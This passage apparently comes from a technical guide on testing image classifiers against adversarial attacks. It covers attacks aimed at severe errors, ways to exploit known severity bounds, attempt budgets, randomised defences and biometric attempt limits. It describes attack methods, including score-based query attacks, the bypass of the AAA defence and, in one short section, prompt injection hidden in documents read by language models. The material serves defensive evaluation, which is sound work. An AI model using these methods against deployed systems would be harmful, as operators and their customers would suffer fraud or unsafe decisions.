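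Yu and colleagues pushed down the scores of both labels at once, and robust accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. A chart in the same paper shows 56.80% and 26.42% instead. The discrepancy is unexplained, but accuracy roughly halves in both cases.

A bound on severity creates the same problem, because every permitted label can act as a dummy label. An attack on a photograph of a pedestrian may stop once the network outputs "fallen branch", which is harmless, without searching for a change that would make it output "clear road".

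### Attacks that seek distant labels

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, designed attacks to cause severe mistakes. They used the same dataset, biological tree and severity measure as Bertinetto and colleagues. The dataset, iNaturalist-H, contains photographs of 1,010 species. A mistake scores 1 if the true and predicted species belong to the same genus and 7 if they come from different kingdoms.

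They also tried to reduce severity by adversarially training networks with a curriculum. The network first learns to tell three kingdoms apart, then moves down the tree one level at a time until it reaches species. When a category splits, each new label starts with the weights of the category above it.

The next table compares networks trained with and without the curriculum. The attack runs fifty steps of projected gradient descent and succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. Each row uses the same budget for training and testing. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, are calculated from its figures by multiplying the share of mislabelled images by the average severity of a mistake.

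| Budget and training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average mistake, unaltered | Average mistake, attacked | Severity per image, unaltered | Severity per image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, ordinary order | 31.40% | 12.33% | 3.21 | 3.20 | 2.20 | 2.81 |
| 4/255, curriculum | 32.84% | 13.36% | 3.04 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 2.65 |
| 6/255, ordinary order | 24.87% | 7.13% | 3.44 | 3.44 | 2.58 | 3.19 |
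| 6/255, curriculum | 27.19% | 8.32% | 3.28 | 3.29 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| 8/255, ordinary order | 19.65% | 4.31% | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.55 |
| 8/255, curriculum | 23.29% | 6.07% | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.68 | 3.28 |

The average severity of a mistake hardly changes under attack. For the network trained at 8/255 without the curriculum, it falls slightly, from 3.76 to 3.71. But the attack adds about 15 mistakes per hundred images, so severity per image rises by about 18%, a harm that the average per mistake does not show.

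The average barely moves partly because Jeanneret and colleagues altered only images that the network had labelled correctly. Of the 96 mistakes per hundred images in that row, 80 were there before the attack, and they dominate the average. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* reports the share of mistakes that stay within the right broad class. This measure has a similar weakness, since extra mild mistakes raise it.

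The curriculum lowers severity per image at every budget, even though attacks add more severity with it than without it. At 8/255, the attack adds 0.60 per image with the curriculum and 0.53 without it, and the added amounts at the smaller budgets are also slightly higher with the curriculum. The reduction comes entirely from the networks' fewer and milder mistakes on unaltered images. Even the best of these networks mislabels two thirds of unaltered images, so all of them are too inaccurate for most practical uses.

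To look for severe mistakes, Jeanneret and colleagues limited which labels the attack considers. One version aims only for labels at or above a chosen height in the tree, and another only for labels at or below it. A third version compares the highest score inside the image's true group with the highest score in each other group, and tries to push the image out of its true group. The table shows the results at height 3, where the groups are biological orders, for the network trained at 8/255 without the curriculum. The last two columns are again derived from the paper's figures.

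| Attack | Accuracy | Average mistake | Severity per image | Average severity of new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.65% | 3.76 | 3.02 | – |
| Any wrong label | 4.31% | 3.71 | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| Near labels only | 5.13% | 3.57 | 3.39 | 2.5 |
| Distant labels only | 5.35% | 3.79 | 3.59 | 4.0 |
| Out of the order | 5.65% | 3.87 | 3.65 | 4.5 |

The group attack causes slightly fewer mistakes than the ordinary one, but each new mistake is about one level more severe. At greater heights, its mistakes are even more severe but less frequent, and severity per image falls. Height 3 gives the highest total severity for this network.

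A real attacker has no reason to leave mislabelled images alone. In a further test, Jeanneret and colleagues combined the group attack with AutoAttack and also applied it to images that the network had assigned to the wrong species but the right order. The average mistake rose to 4.92, and severity per image rose to about 4.7, more than 50% higher than without an attack. Engineers should therefore test attacks on every image that hasn't already caused a severe error, including those with a harmless wrong label.

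### How attackers can exploit the bound

An operator should assume that attackers know the bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defence may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A cost matrix meets neither condition. The harm of a mistake depends on what the system does, so the operator can't simply change the matrix after a leak, and anyone who watches how the system reacts to different objects can reconstruct much of it. An attacker who knows the bound can exploit it in at least four ways.

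#### Starting near a severe error

Some inputs need much less alteration than others to cause a severe error. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) proposed an "adversarial distance", which estimates how hard it is to move an input into a given class without carrying out the attack. It was meant to help defenders find vulnerable inputs, but attackers can compute it too.

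Suppose an attack causes severe errors on 2% of random photographs. An attacker who takes 50 independent photographs has a 64% chance of getting at least one that is vulnerable. With a copy of the network, they can find the vulnerable photograph before submitting anything, and they may not need to alter it if the network already mislabels it. To measure this risk, engineers can divide the test images into sets of 50, each resembling what one attacker could collect, and count the sets that contain at least one vulnerable image.

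#### Leaving the perturbation set

A bound tested with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel doesn't cover an attacker who changes a few pixels by much more. Carlini and Wagner found that changing an average of 5.9 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network give the easiest wrong label, and an average of 24 was enough for the hardest.

Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel budgets describe real attackers poorly, but they consider it almost certain that a network that fails within a small budget will also fail against more realistic attacks. The small-budget test is therefore a useful minimum. They add that an attack outside the stated budget doesn't refute the claim, but it can show that the claim is too narrow to have much practical value.

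Engineers can partly check for this weakness by testing at many budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, calculated from the smallest change that fools the network on each image. If severe errors rise from 1% at 8/255 to 40% at 10/255, the operator should not rely on attackers staying within the budget. The curve covers only larger changes of the same kind, so engineers still need separate tests for stickers, odd camera angles or rearranged scenes.

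#### Using confusions priced at zero

The cost matrix records harm to the operator, but attackers care about their own gain. In its claim, the bank counts an error as severe only if the network reads an amount more than $50 too high. A dishonest tenant could print a pattern on a $900 rent cheque to make the network read it as $100. The landlord would be $800 short until someone noticed, and the bank's test would record no severe error.

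Cost-sensitive training may make this worse, because it doesn't penalise zero-cost confusions and so does less to make the network robust to them. For each zero in the matrix, the operator should ask who could profit from that confusion, including people other than the operator and the usual attacker.

#### Accumulating permitted mistakes

At δ = 0.8, the 2018 similarity bound allows the network to read a $1,111 cheque as $2,222, because each digit is one too high. A test that scores digits separately would count four permitted mistakes and no severe errors, although the payment has doubled.

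A per-pixel budget doesn't force the attacker to choose between the digits, because it allows the full change to every pixel on the cheque. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all the digits. If the attacker spreads it equally over four digits, each digit gets half of the budget, since the squares of four halves add up to one. But the attacker could instead use the whole budget on the thousands digit, which accounts for $1,000 of the $1,111.

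The bank's $50 limit catches this error because it applies to the whole amount, but permitted mistakes can add up across cheques. If a fraudster gets 200 cheques read $50 too high, the bank loses $10,000 without any severe error. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the total discrepancy for each account over a stated period.

Mistakes can also accumulate when one system passes its result to another. Suppose one network reads a 1 as a 2, the bank prints the 2 on a new document, and the next network reads that as a 3. Each network stays within its bound, but after eight such steps a 1 has become a 9. To catch this, engineers need to compare the final result with the original cheque.

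### A test procedure

#### Write an objective for each severe confusion

An attack needs a number to increase. For a harmful label k, engineers can use

mₖ(x′) = zₖ(x′) − max over j ≠ k of zⱼ(x′)

where x′ is the altered image and z is the network's raw score for a label. The result is above zero exactly when the network outputs k. Suppose an image of a pedestrian has raw scores of 6 for "pedestrian", 5 for "fallen branch" and 1 for "clear road", with the other labels lower. An attack that only reduces the score for "pedestrian" to 4 makes the network output "fallen branch". An ordinary test would count this as a success, but the objective for "clear road" is still −4.

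Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found developers using inconsistent objectives, so even a perfect search could have missed existing attacks.

The car in the earlier example has seven severe confusions, so testing it requires seven attack objectives. With hundreds of harmful labels, engineers can save computation by using a single objective, the highest harmful score minus the highest harmless score. They should still attack the most harmful labels separately, since a combined search can get stuck between targets. Bai and colleagues ran a targeted attack from every CIFAR-10 class to each of the other nine, which gives 90 success rates. A table of these rates shows which severe confusions need the most attention.

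#### Include the decision module

The test should count harmful decisions, because the decision module can make an attack easier or harder. If the car keeps its speed only after the network outputs "clear road" in three consecutive frames, the attacker has to fool the network in all three, so a test on single frames would exaggerate the danger. If the module rejects labels with a confidence below 0.9, the attack should continue after the label changes until the wrong label's confidence exceeds 0.9.

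*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes an evaluation in which the developers designed the attack without the system's image compression step, then tested the altered images on the complete system. Those images failed, but this was little evidence of how an attack designed with compression included would perform. Some components, such as compression or a fixed threshold, make it impossible to calculate which small changes would help the attack. Engineers can guide the search with a smooth approximation of the component, but they should always judge success on the real system.

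#### Vary starting points and effort

A search can get stuck, so engineers should repeat it from the original image and from several random points within the budget. For attacks on one particular label, they should also try starting in the direction of a real image of that label. They should increase the number of steps until the result stops changing. In one of Jeanneret and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy was 13.85% after 5 steps, 11.44% after 10, 11.07% after 50 and 11.06% after 100. Fifty steps were enough there, but other networks need many more, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

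A result that has stopped changing shows only that the attack being used has reached its limit. An attack that stops at the dummy label would not have revealed the weakness that Yu and colleagues found, even with more steps.

Athalye and colleagues also argue against artificial limits on the attacker's computation. A network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. In a USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a defence that an attacker could break in a day on a GPU cluster.

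The test should include human attackers when the attacker is not limited to small pixel changes. More than 500 people took part in a contest that Nasr and colleagues organised, and together they succeeded in every language-model scenario they attacked. Algorithms are far better than people at finding small pixel changes, but people may be better at thinking of a disguise or a misleading sticker.

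#### Report the worst result for each image

Suppose engineers attack 1,000 photographs of pedestrians with three objectives (the numbers are invented).

| Target | Photographs on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cyclist | 60 |
| Plastic bag | 50 |
| Clear road | 40 |
| At least one of the three | 110 |

At least one of the three attacks succeeds on 11% of the photographs, so the severe error rate to report is at least 11%. The strongest attack alone gives 6% and the average of the three gives 5%, but both figures are too low because an attacker can choose a different target for each photograph. Adding the three counts gives 15%, which is too high because it counts some photographs more than once. Athalye and colleagues also recommend keeping the most successful attack for each image.

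Engineers should apply the same rule to different starting points and numbers of steps. Their report should state the budget, the objectives and the version of the decision module. It should also give the result for each severe confusion as well as the total, so that someone who later finds a better attack on one confusion can see which figure it changes.

### Signs of a weak test

Some results show that an attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs. Pintor and colleagues added automatic checks for six kinds of failure, one of which overlaps with the first list. The table combines the two lists.

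| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| One large step succeeds more often than many small ones | The longer search is getting stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box calculations are misleading |
| Random changes find errors that the attack missed | The attack is searching badly |
| A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate | The attack isn't using the extra freedom |
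| The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change | The search is getting stuck, or its objective is wrong |
| The calculated direction is zero or produces an error | Rounding, or a component that blocks the calculation |
| Tiny random changes strongly affect the objective | Randomness or instability in the network |
| The objective is still improving when the attack ends | Too few steps, or steps that are too small |
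| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real system | The attack ignores part of the defence |
| The attack finds a harmful image but returns a different one | A fault in the attack software |

The software fault is easy to overlook. Pintor and colleagues found that projected gradient descent in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image it had generated, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. An engineer who uses such a tool should check that it returns the best image from the whole search.

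Testing an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image is especially useful for a bound on severity. Such an attack could replace a photograph of a pedestrian with one of an empty road, which the network should label "clear road", so an attack aimed at that label should succeed on every image. If it succeeds on only 70%, the search is failing on the other 30%, and the success rate measured within the budget is probably too low as well.

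Engineers should also check which labels the attack produces. If most of its successes produce harmless labels, it was probably designed to cause any mistake, not specifically a harmful one. If its successes are concentrated on a few labels, like the cluster on 3 and 8 that Sengupta and colleagues couldn't explain, an attacker may be able to target those labels.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a test with none of these signs can still miss a stronger attack, just as software that passes its tests can still contain bugs. The result also applies only to the system that the engineers attacked. If the developers respond by retraining the network or changing the decision module, the engineers need to design new attacks, because the old ones were adapted to the previous version's defence.

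## Keeping the bound over many attempts

Certificates and attack tests both produce a rate per input, but most attackers can submit more than one input. At the 7.6% limit derived earlier from a certified test set, an attacker with five independent tries has up to a 33% chance of causing at least one severe error, and nine tries raise that to about 51%. The operator therefore also needs an attempt budget, the number of inputs an attacker can submit before the operator stops them.

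### The arithmetic

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Attempts needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% | 69 |
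| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,932 |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is just under 1%. When this total chance is small, it is close to n × p, where n is the number of attempts and p is the chance of success per attempt. Even if the attempts are dependent, the total cannot exceed n × p as long as no single attempt has a chance of success higher than p.

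An operator who can tolerate a total risk T can solve the formula for the budget:

n = ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p)

Reducing the number of allowed attempts is often easier than improving the network. To keep the total probability of a misclassification at 1% over 100 attempts, the network needs an error rate of 0.01%, and confirming that rate by sampling takes about 30,000 tests without an error. If only ten attempts are allowed, a rate of 0.1% is enough, and about 3,000 tests without an error can confirm it.

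### When attempts are not independent

The formula can overstate the risk. Suppose a thief has one stolen cheque, and the network misreads 1% of cheques on average. If every cheque has a 1% chance of being misread on each try, 69 tries give the thief a 50% chance of success. But if the network always misreads one cheque in a hundred and never the others, the thief's chance stays at 1% however often they try. A test that submits each cheque once can't distinguish these cases, so engineers should also submit each test input several times, taking a new photograph each time to introduce small differences.

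The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief can find the digits separately in at most 40 tries.

Many classifiers give a similar signal by returning their scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes how attackers use it. The attacker makes a small change to the image and keeps it if the correct label's lead over its strongest rival shrinks. They repeat this until the lead drops below zero or they run out of queries. Nearly all the queries return the correct label, so they look like failures, but they bring the attacker closer to a mistake. The success rate of the first query is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of the thousandth.

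An operator can hide the scores or distort them. One defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), leaves the label unchanged but alters the reported lead. Its first version divides the possible leads into intervals and reverses the order within each. With intervals of length 6, a true fall in the lead from 5 to 4 appears as a rise from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a change that helped. An attacker who knows about the reversal can instead keep the changes that appear to raise the lead.

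A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this. Fu and colleagues bypassed it by lowering the reported lead until that stopped working, then raising it until that stopped working too, and they kept alternating. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Their own defence cuts each interval into thin alternating strips, so that an attacker can't tell whether a lower reported lead is an improvement. They report that it outperforms earlier defences of this type even under adaptive attacks, but an operator should wait for independent tests before relying on it. The method does not protect against attackers who use only the predicted label, and it can mislead a decision module that relies on the network's confidence.

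None of this affects an attacker who can search offline on a copy of the network.

### Why randomness helps persistent attackers

Some defences add fresh random noise each time they label an input, which makes their answers harder to predict. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly until the noise produces a mistake, which they call the "Nag Factor". This requires no search and no knowledge beyond the returned label.

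If a randomised classifier labels a particular image correctly with probability c, it does so N times in a row with probability c^N, which shrinks as N grows unless c is 1. If the operator fixes the noise once and reuses it, the classifier gets the image right every time or wrong every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the attempt.

Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 images and c = 0.9. With fixed noise, the classifier gets about 900 right, however many times the attacker repeats them. With fresh noise, it also gets about 900 right on the first try, but it gets only about 349 right on all of the first ten tries and about 10 right on all of the first 44. Fixed noise is better on average but not for every image, because the 100 or so images misclassified on the first try are misclassified every time.

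Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a vote among noisy copies. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided the results into groups, and treated the majority label in each group as one prediction. As the number of attempts rose, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise for every group size, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues used. The paper shows the loss only as curves.

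If 60% of an image's noisy copies get the correct label and 40% get one wrong label, a vote of 100 copies goes wrong about 2% of the time (counting half of the ties as errors). After 100 submissions of that image, the chance of at least one mistake is about 89%. If 80% of the copies get the correct label, the vote practically never goes wrong. Large votes therefore protect most images, but not those near a tie. The experiment used unaltered images, and an attacker could cause more errors by first altering an image to move it towards a tie.

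Repetition also weakens the certified limits from smoothing. The 0.1% chance allowed earlier for a prediction that differs from the smoothed classifier's label applies to each submission, so over a thousand repeats the chance of at least one such prediction could reach 63%.

Keeping the noise fixed would prevent this, but it would invalidate the certificate, because the proof requires a fair random sample of noise. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can design an image against it. An operator who relies on a smoothing certificate has to draw fresh noise for each attempt and limit repeats in some other way.

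Lucas and colleagues also asked whether fixed noise makes a defence easier to break with a white-box attack. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to smoothing once the vote used about five copies. The results were nearly identical for a defence that uses an energy-based model to clean up noisy images. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The next table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy.

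| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| New noise each time | 88% |
| Two fixed patterns in turn | 83% |
| One fixed pattern | 67% |

Using three noise patterns in turn gave the same result as using new noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, and recommend avoiding randomness where possible. But DiffPure lost 21 percentage points with one fixed pattern, which is a large loss if each attacker has only one try. If every image had the same 88% chance of surviving each attempt, the randomised version would fall below the fixed version's 67% on the fourth attempt. If some images are much more vulnerable than others, this drop would happen later or not at all.

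### When attempts are few

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three defences that randomly alter an image before the network classifies it. The defences helped against black-box attackers and against attackers who knew the network but not the defence, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. White-box attackers who adapted to the defences defeated all three, although more randomness forced them to run more steps or make larger changes to the image. Sharad and colleagues suggest that a randomised classifier may be safe where the attacker has to keep changes small or produce them in real time.

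Their security test allows the attacker N submissions but only one for each starting image, so that trivial variations of one successful image can't raise the success rate. This rule also excludes the attack that Lucas and colleagues describe, so the two papers' advice applies to defending against different attackers. Randomness is more useful at a staffed gate, where a failed disguise leads to arrest, than on a website where anyone can try again.

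Suppose an attacker with a copy of the network finds an altered cheque that fools it under 30% of the possible noise patterns. If the system draws fresh noise for each submission, the cheque has a 30% chance of succeeding on one submission and an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. If the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it, they can check offline whether the cheque works and submit it only if it does. If the noise is fixed and the attacker doesn't know it, resubmitting the cheque leaves the chance at 30%. A secret fixed pattern looks best in this example, but the attacker may work it out from the system's answers or steal it.

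### Biometric login

Phones and login services already combine an error rate with an attempt limit when they recognise a face or fingerprint. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the American standards agency, require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. Testers measure this rate with people who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate the owner.

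Android Developers Blog (2018) explains that such a rate isn't enough because it measures accuracy on random inputs and gives little information about an active attacker, who might hold up a photograph of the owner. NIST therefore also recommends that the system accept fewer than 7% of fakes, such as photographs or moulded fingerprints. This limit allows fakes to be accepted at up to 700 times the false match rate.

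NIST allows a biometric system five consecutive failures, or ten if it has fake detection that meets NIST's requirements. After that, the system must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures in total, or 100 with fake detection, it must disable biometric login.

The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts phone sensors into three classes. All three allow a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000. Class 3, the strongest, may accept at most 7% of fakes, Class 2 at most 20% and Class 1 at most 30%. These limits seem to be averages over different kinds of fake, because every class allows up to 40% for a single kind, although the rules strongly recommend less. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that each system is exactly at its limit.

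| Attacker and limit | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random person, NIST | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Random person, Android | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Fake, NIST or Android Class 3 | 7% | 19.6% | 30.4% | 51.6% |
| Fake, Android Class 2 | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 89.3% |
| Fake, Android Class 1 | 30% | 65.7% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| Most effective kind of fake, any Android class | 40% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 99.4% |

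The attempt limit works well against a random person but poorly against someone with a fake. If a fake has a 7% chance of working on each attempt and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.9%, and NIST's delays would add only 45 minutes. In practice, a given fake may work on some owners' phones and never on others, in which case the overall chance of success would stay closer to 7%.

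As well as limiting attempts, NIST allows a biometric to be used only together with a physical device, so an attacker needs the owner's phone or key as well as the fake. Its general limit for other login methods is also 100 consecutive failures. That suits a random six-digit code, which 100 guesses would find only 0.01% of the time, but the same limit gives much less protection when each attempt has a 7% chance of success.

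Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that the limit for strong protection should be closer to 1%. At 1%, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds would be 4.9% instead of 30.4%.

#### How certain is the 7%?

In Android's test procedure, testers first look for the best attack. For a face sensor, they may bend a printed photograph at the cheeks, change the lighting, and move the photograph in steps of ten degrees to find the angle that unlocks the phone most reliably. They then attack the phones of at least ten people, at least ten times each, and calculate the share of attempts that succeed.

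The Android Open Source Project recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which it says takes 385 attempts per person and about 32 hours in total. With that margin, a measured success rate of 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. At 12%, at least one of five attempts succeeds 47% of the time.

Extra attempts on the same ten people don't show how much owners differ. Suppose a fake always works for one owner in ten and never for the others. Its true success rate is 10%, too high for Class 3, but there is a 35% chance that none of the ten people in the test is vulnerable. The measured rate would then be zero, no matter how many times the testers repeated the attack.

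#### Many accounts

An attempt limit on each account doesn't limit the total number of attempts. At NIST's false match rate, a random person who tried five times on each of 10,000 accounts would get into about five of them on average, and would have a 99.3% chance of getting into at least one. These figures assume independent attempts, but repeated tries by the same person on one account are probably far from independent, since a face that doesn't match once is unlikely to match on the next try. Even one try per account, though, gives an average of one success and a 63% chance of at least one.

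Requiring a physical device makes this attack much harder, because the attacker would need 10,000 phones. NIST also recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device, since a central service is open to attacks on a larger scale. A cheque-reading app has no such barrier. A fraudster who opens 200 accounts and deposits five cheques in each has 1,000 attempts. At the bank's limit of 0.1%, the chance of at least one severe error is 63%.

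### One attempt and many in language models

The same problem arises with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model reads. The success rate of a single attempt is of limited use to a buyer because an attacker can send many documents, or put one page where thousands of copies of the model will read it.

Developers need to measure the attack success rate over many attempts directly. In a hypothetical test, injections succeed in 5% of scenarios after one attempt and in 40% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the second figure would be 99.4%, so the scenarios must differ. One explanation is that injections never succeed in 60% of scenarios and succeed on one attempt in eight in the others. The developers should then look for what the vulnerable scenarios have in common, since reducing the average success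 rate per attempt might leave those scenarios just as vulnerable after 100 attempts.

### Tools for enforcing the bound

#### Attempt limits

Android recently tightened its limits on guessing a PIN, pattern or password. According to the Android Open Source Project, the old minimum rules allowed 110 guesses in a day and 1,800 in five years. The new default, introduced in an update to Android 16, allows 12 in a day and 19 in five years, and blocks all guesses after the twentieth wrong one. For a random four-digit PIN, this cuts an attacker's chance of guessing it within five years from 18% to 0.2%. Each percentage is the number of guesses allowed divided by the 10,000 possible PINs, because the attacker never needs to repeat a guess.

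People don't choose PINs at random, however. The project cites a study in which 100 guesses were enough to find 16.2% of real PINs. If four-digit PINs were random, 100 guesses would find 1% of them. Attackers try the most common PINs first, so their early guesses are the most likely to succeed. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can likewise start with the image most likely to be misclassified. The average success rate over test images then understates the risk of the first few attempts, which even a strict limit allows.

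The new Android rules can ignore a repeated wrong guess, because a capable attacker would never try the same PIN twice. That makes sense for a PIN check, which always gives the same answer for the same PIN. A system with a randomised classifier has to count repeats, since each one gives the attacker another chance.

A login system can also detect failed attempts, but a cheque reader can't, because a failed attack is just a cheque that the network reads correctly. The bank therefore has to count deposits instead of failures, so its limit of five cheques before a review also affects honest customers.

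Limits on consecutive failures also give weak protection against someone with regular access to the user's device. NIST advises services to disregard earlier failures after a successful login, which spares genuine users but also resets the count for an attacker. If a flatmate tries a fake fingerprint four times a day, and the owner unlocks the phone between each day's attempts, the flatmate can make 120 attempts in a month without reaching a limit of five.

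Strict limits on attempts also inconvenience the people they protect. Android allows sensors to reject genuine owners 10% of the time, so if rejections were independent, an owner's first three attempts would all fail about once in a thousand times. This will happen more often to someone with wet hands. An attacker can also deliberately use up the allowed attempts to lock the owner out.

#### Detecting related queries

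An attacker who queries the system to find a mistake usually submits many versions of one image. The operator can store a compact description of each input, compare new inputs with recent ones, and flag groups that are too similar. Fu and colleagues note that this detection limits how many queries an attacker can make, which forces the attacker to use methods that need fewer.

Repeated attempts give the defender more chances to detect an attack. If each related query has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, an attack that needs 1,000 queries has only a 0.004% chance of escaping notice, while one that needs five has a 95% chance. Detection is therefore useful against long searches on the live system, but it will rarely catch an attacker who finishes the search on a copy. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts or weeks, so the operator has to compare inputs across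 accounts and store them for longer.

Honest users submit similar images too, such as when someone photographs the same cheque three times because the first two pictures were blurred. Suppose a bank receives a million deposits a day, ten of which belong to attacks. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct ones. Blocking every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers, so the bank would need a milder response, such as delaying payment while someone checks the cheque.

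#### Refusing to classify doubtful inputs

A system can refuse to label an input when the network isn't confident enough, and pass it to a person or choose a safe action. This makes severe errors harder to cause, but an attacker can instead force a refusal, which is easier.

The pedestrian example from the section on certificates shows how large this effect can be. Assume there are only two labels and the boundary between them is flat. The smoothed classifier uses noise of 0.5 and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.80, and the system refuses any label with a probability below 0.70.

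| Attacker's aim | L2 change needed, no refusals | L2 change needed, with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system accept "clear road" | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Make the system refuse | – | 0.16 |

The rule increases the change needed for an accepted mistake by about 60%, but an attacker can force a refusal with less than a quarter of that change. Raising the threshold widens the gap because it makes accepted mistakes harder to cause and refusals easier.

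Engineers should therefore report the system's rejection rate both on unaltered inputs and when an attacker tries to force refusals within the budget. As with severe errors, testing with an attack gives only a lower limit on the second rate. Suppose a bank's system normally refuses 2% of 100,000 daily cheques, and the bank has staff to check 3,000. If an attacker submits another 5,000 cheques and forces refusals on 80% of them, the staff have 6,000 to check. They may fall behind or start approving cheques without reading them carefully.

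The harm of a refusal depends on what happens next. If a car stops whenever its network is unsure, an attacker who forces refusals can stop it on a clear road. The operator should give this outcome its own column in the cost matrix. On a phone, a refusal usually leads to a PIN prompt, and an attacker may prefer to guess the PIN.

The operator can count refusals. If each failed attack on the cheque reader has a 50% chance of causing a refusal, a bank that blocks an account after three refusals stops an attacker after six failures on average. But an attacker with a copy of the network can avoid most refusals by submitting only images that the copy labels confidently.

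#### Monitoring and retesting

The success rate used to set an attempt budget is measured on one date. NIST notes that login methods usually become less resistant to attack as threats evolve. An organisation that keeps using a method on NIST's restricted list must plan how to replace it. The operator of a neural network could likewise decide in advance what error rate would make them withdraw it and what would replace it. Android's face test mainly covers copies of the owner's face, such as photographs and masks. The Android project says other attacks, such as patterns of LEDs, could plausibly work in future, and that it would then revise the test.

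An operator can monitor a live system by checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. If a bank checks 300 cheques a day and severe errors rise to 1% of deposits, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If a small group of fraudsters causes errors on only 0.01% of deposits, the bank will take about 33 days on average to find the first one. Random checks are therefore too slow for rare attacks. The bank should also check large payments, refused inputs and customer complaints, while keeping the random sample so that it can still estimate the overall rate.

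The operator should repeat the attack tests whenever the network, the decision module or the mix of inputs changes, and whenever someone publishes a relevant new attack. A new version of the network also gives attackers another try with old images. Suppose a fraudster has kept 100 altered images that failed, and each has an independent 1% chance of working after an update. The chance that at least one works is 63%. Engineers can reduce this risk by saving suspicious inputs from live use and running them through each new version before release, although they won't have the images that the fraudster tested only on a copy of the network.
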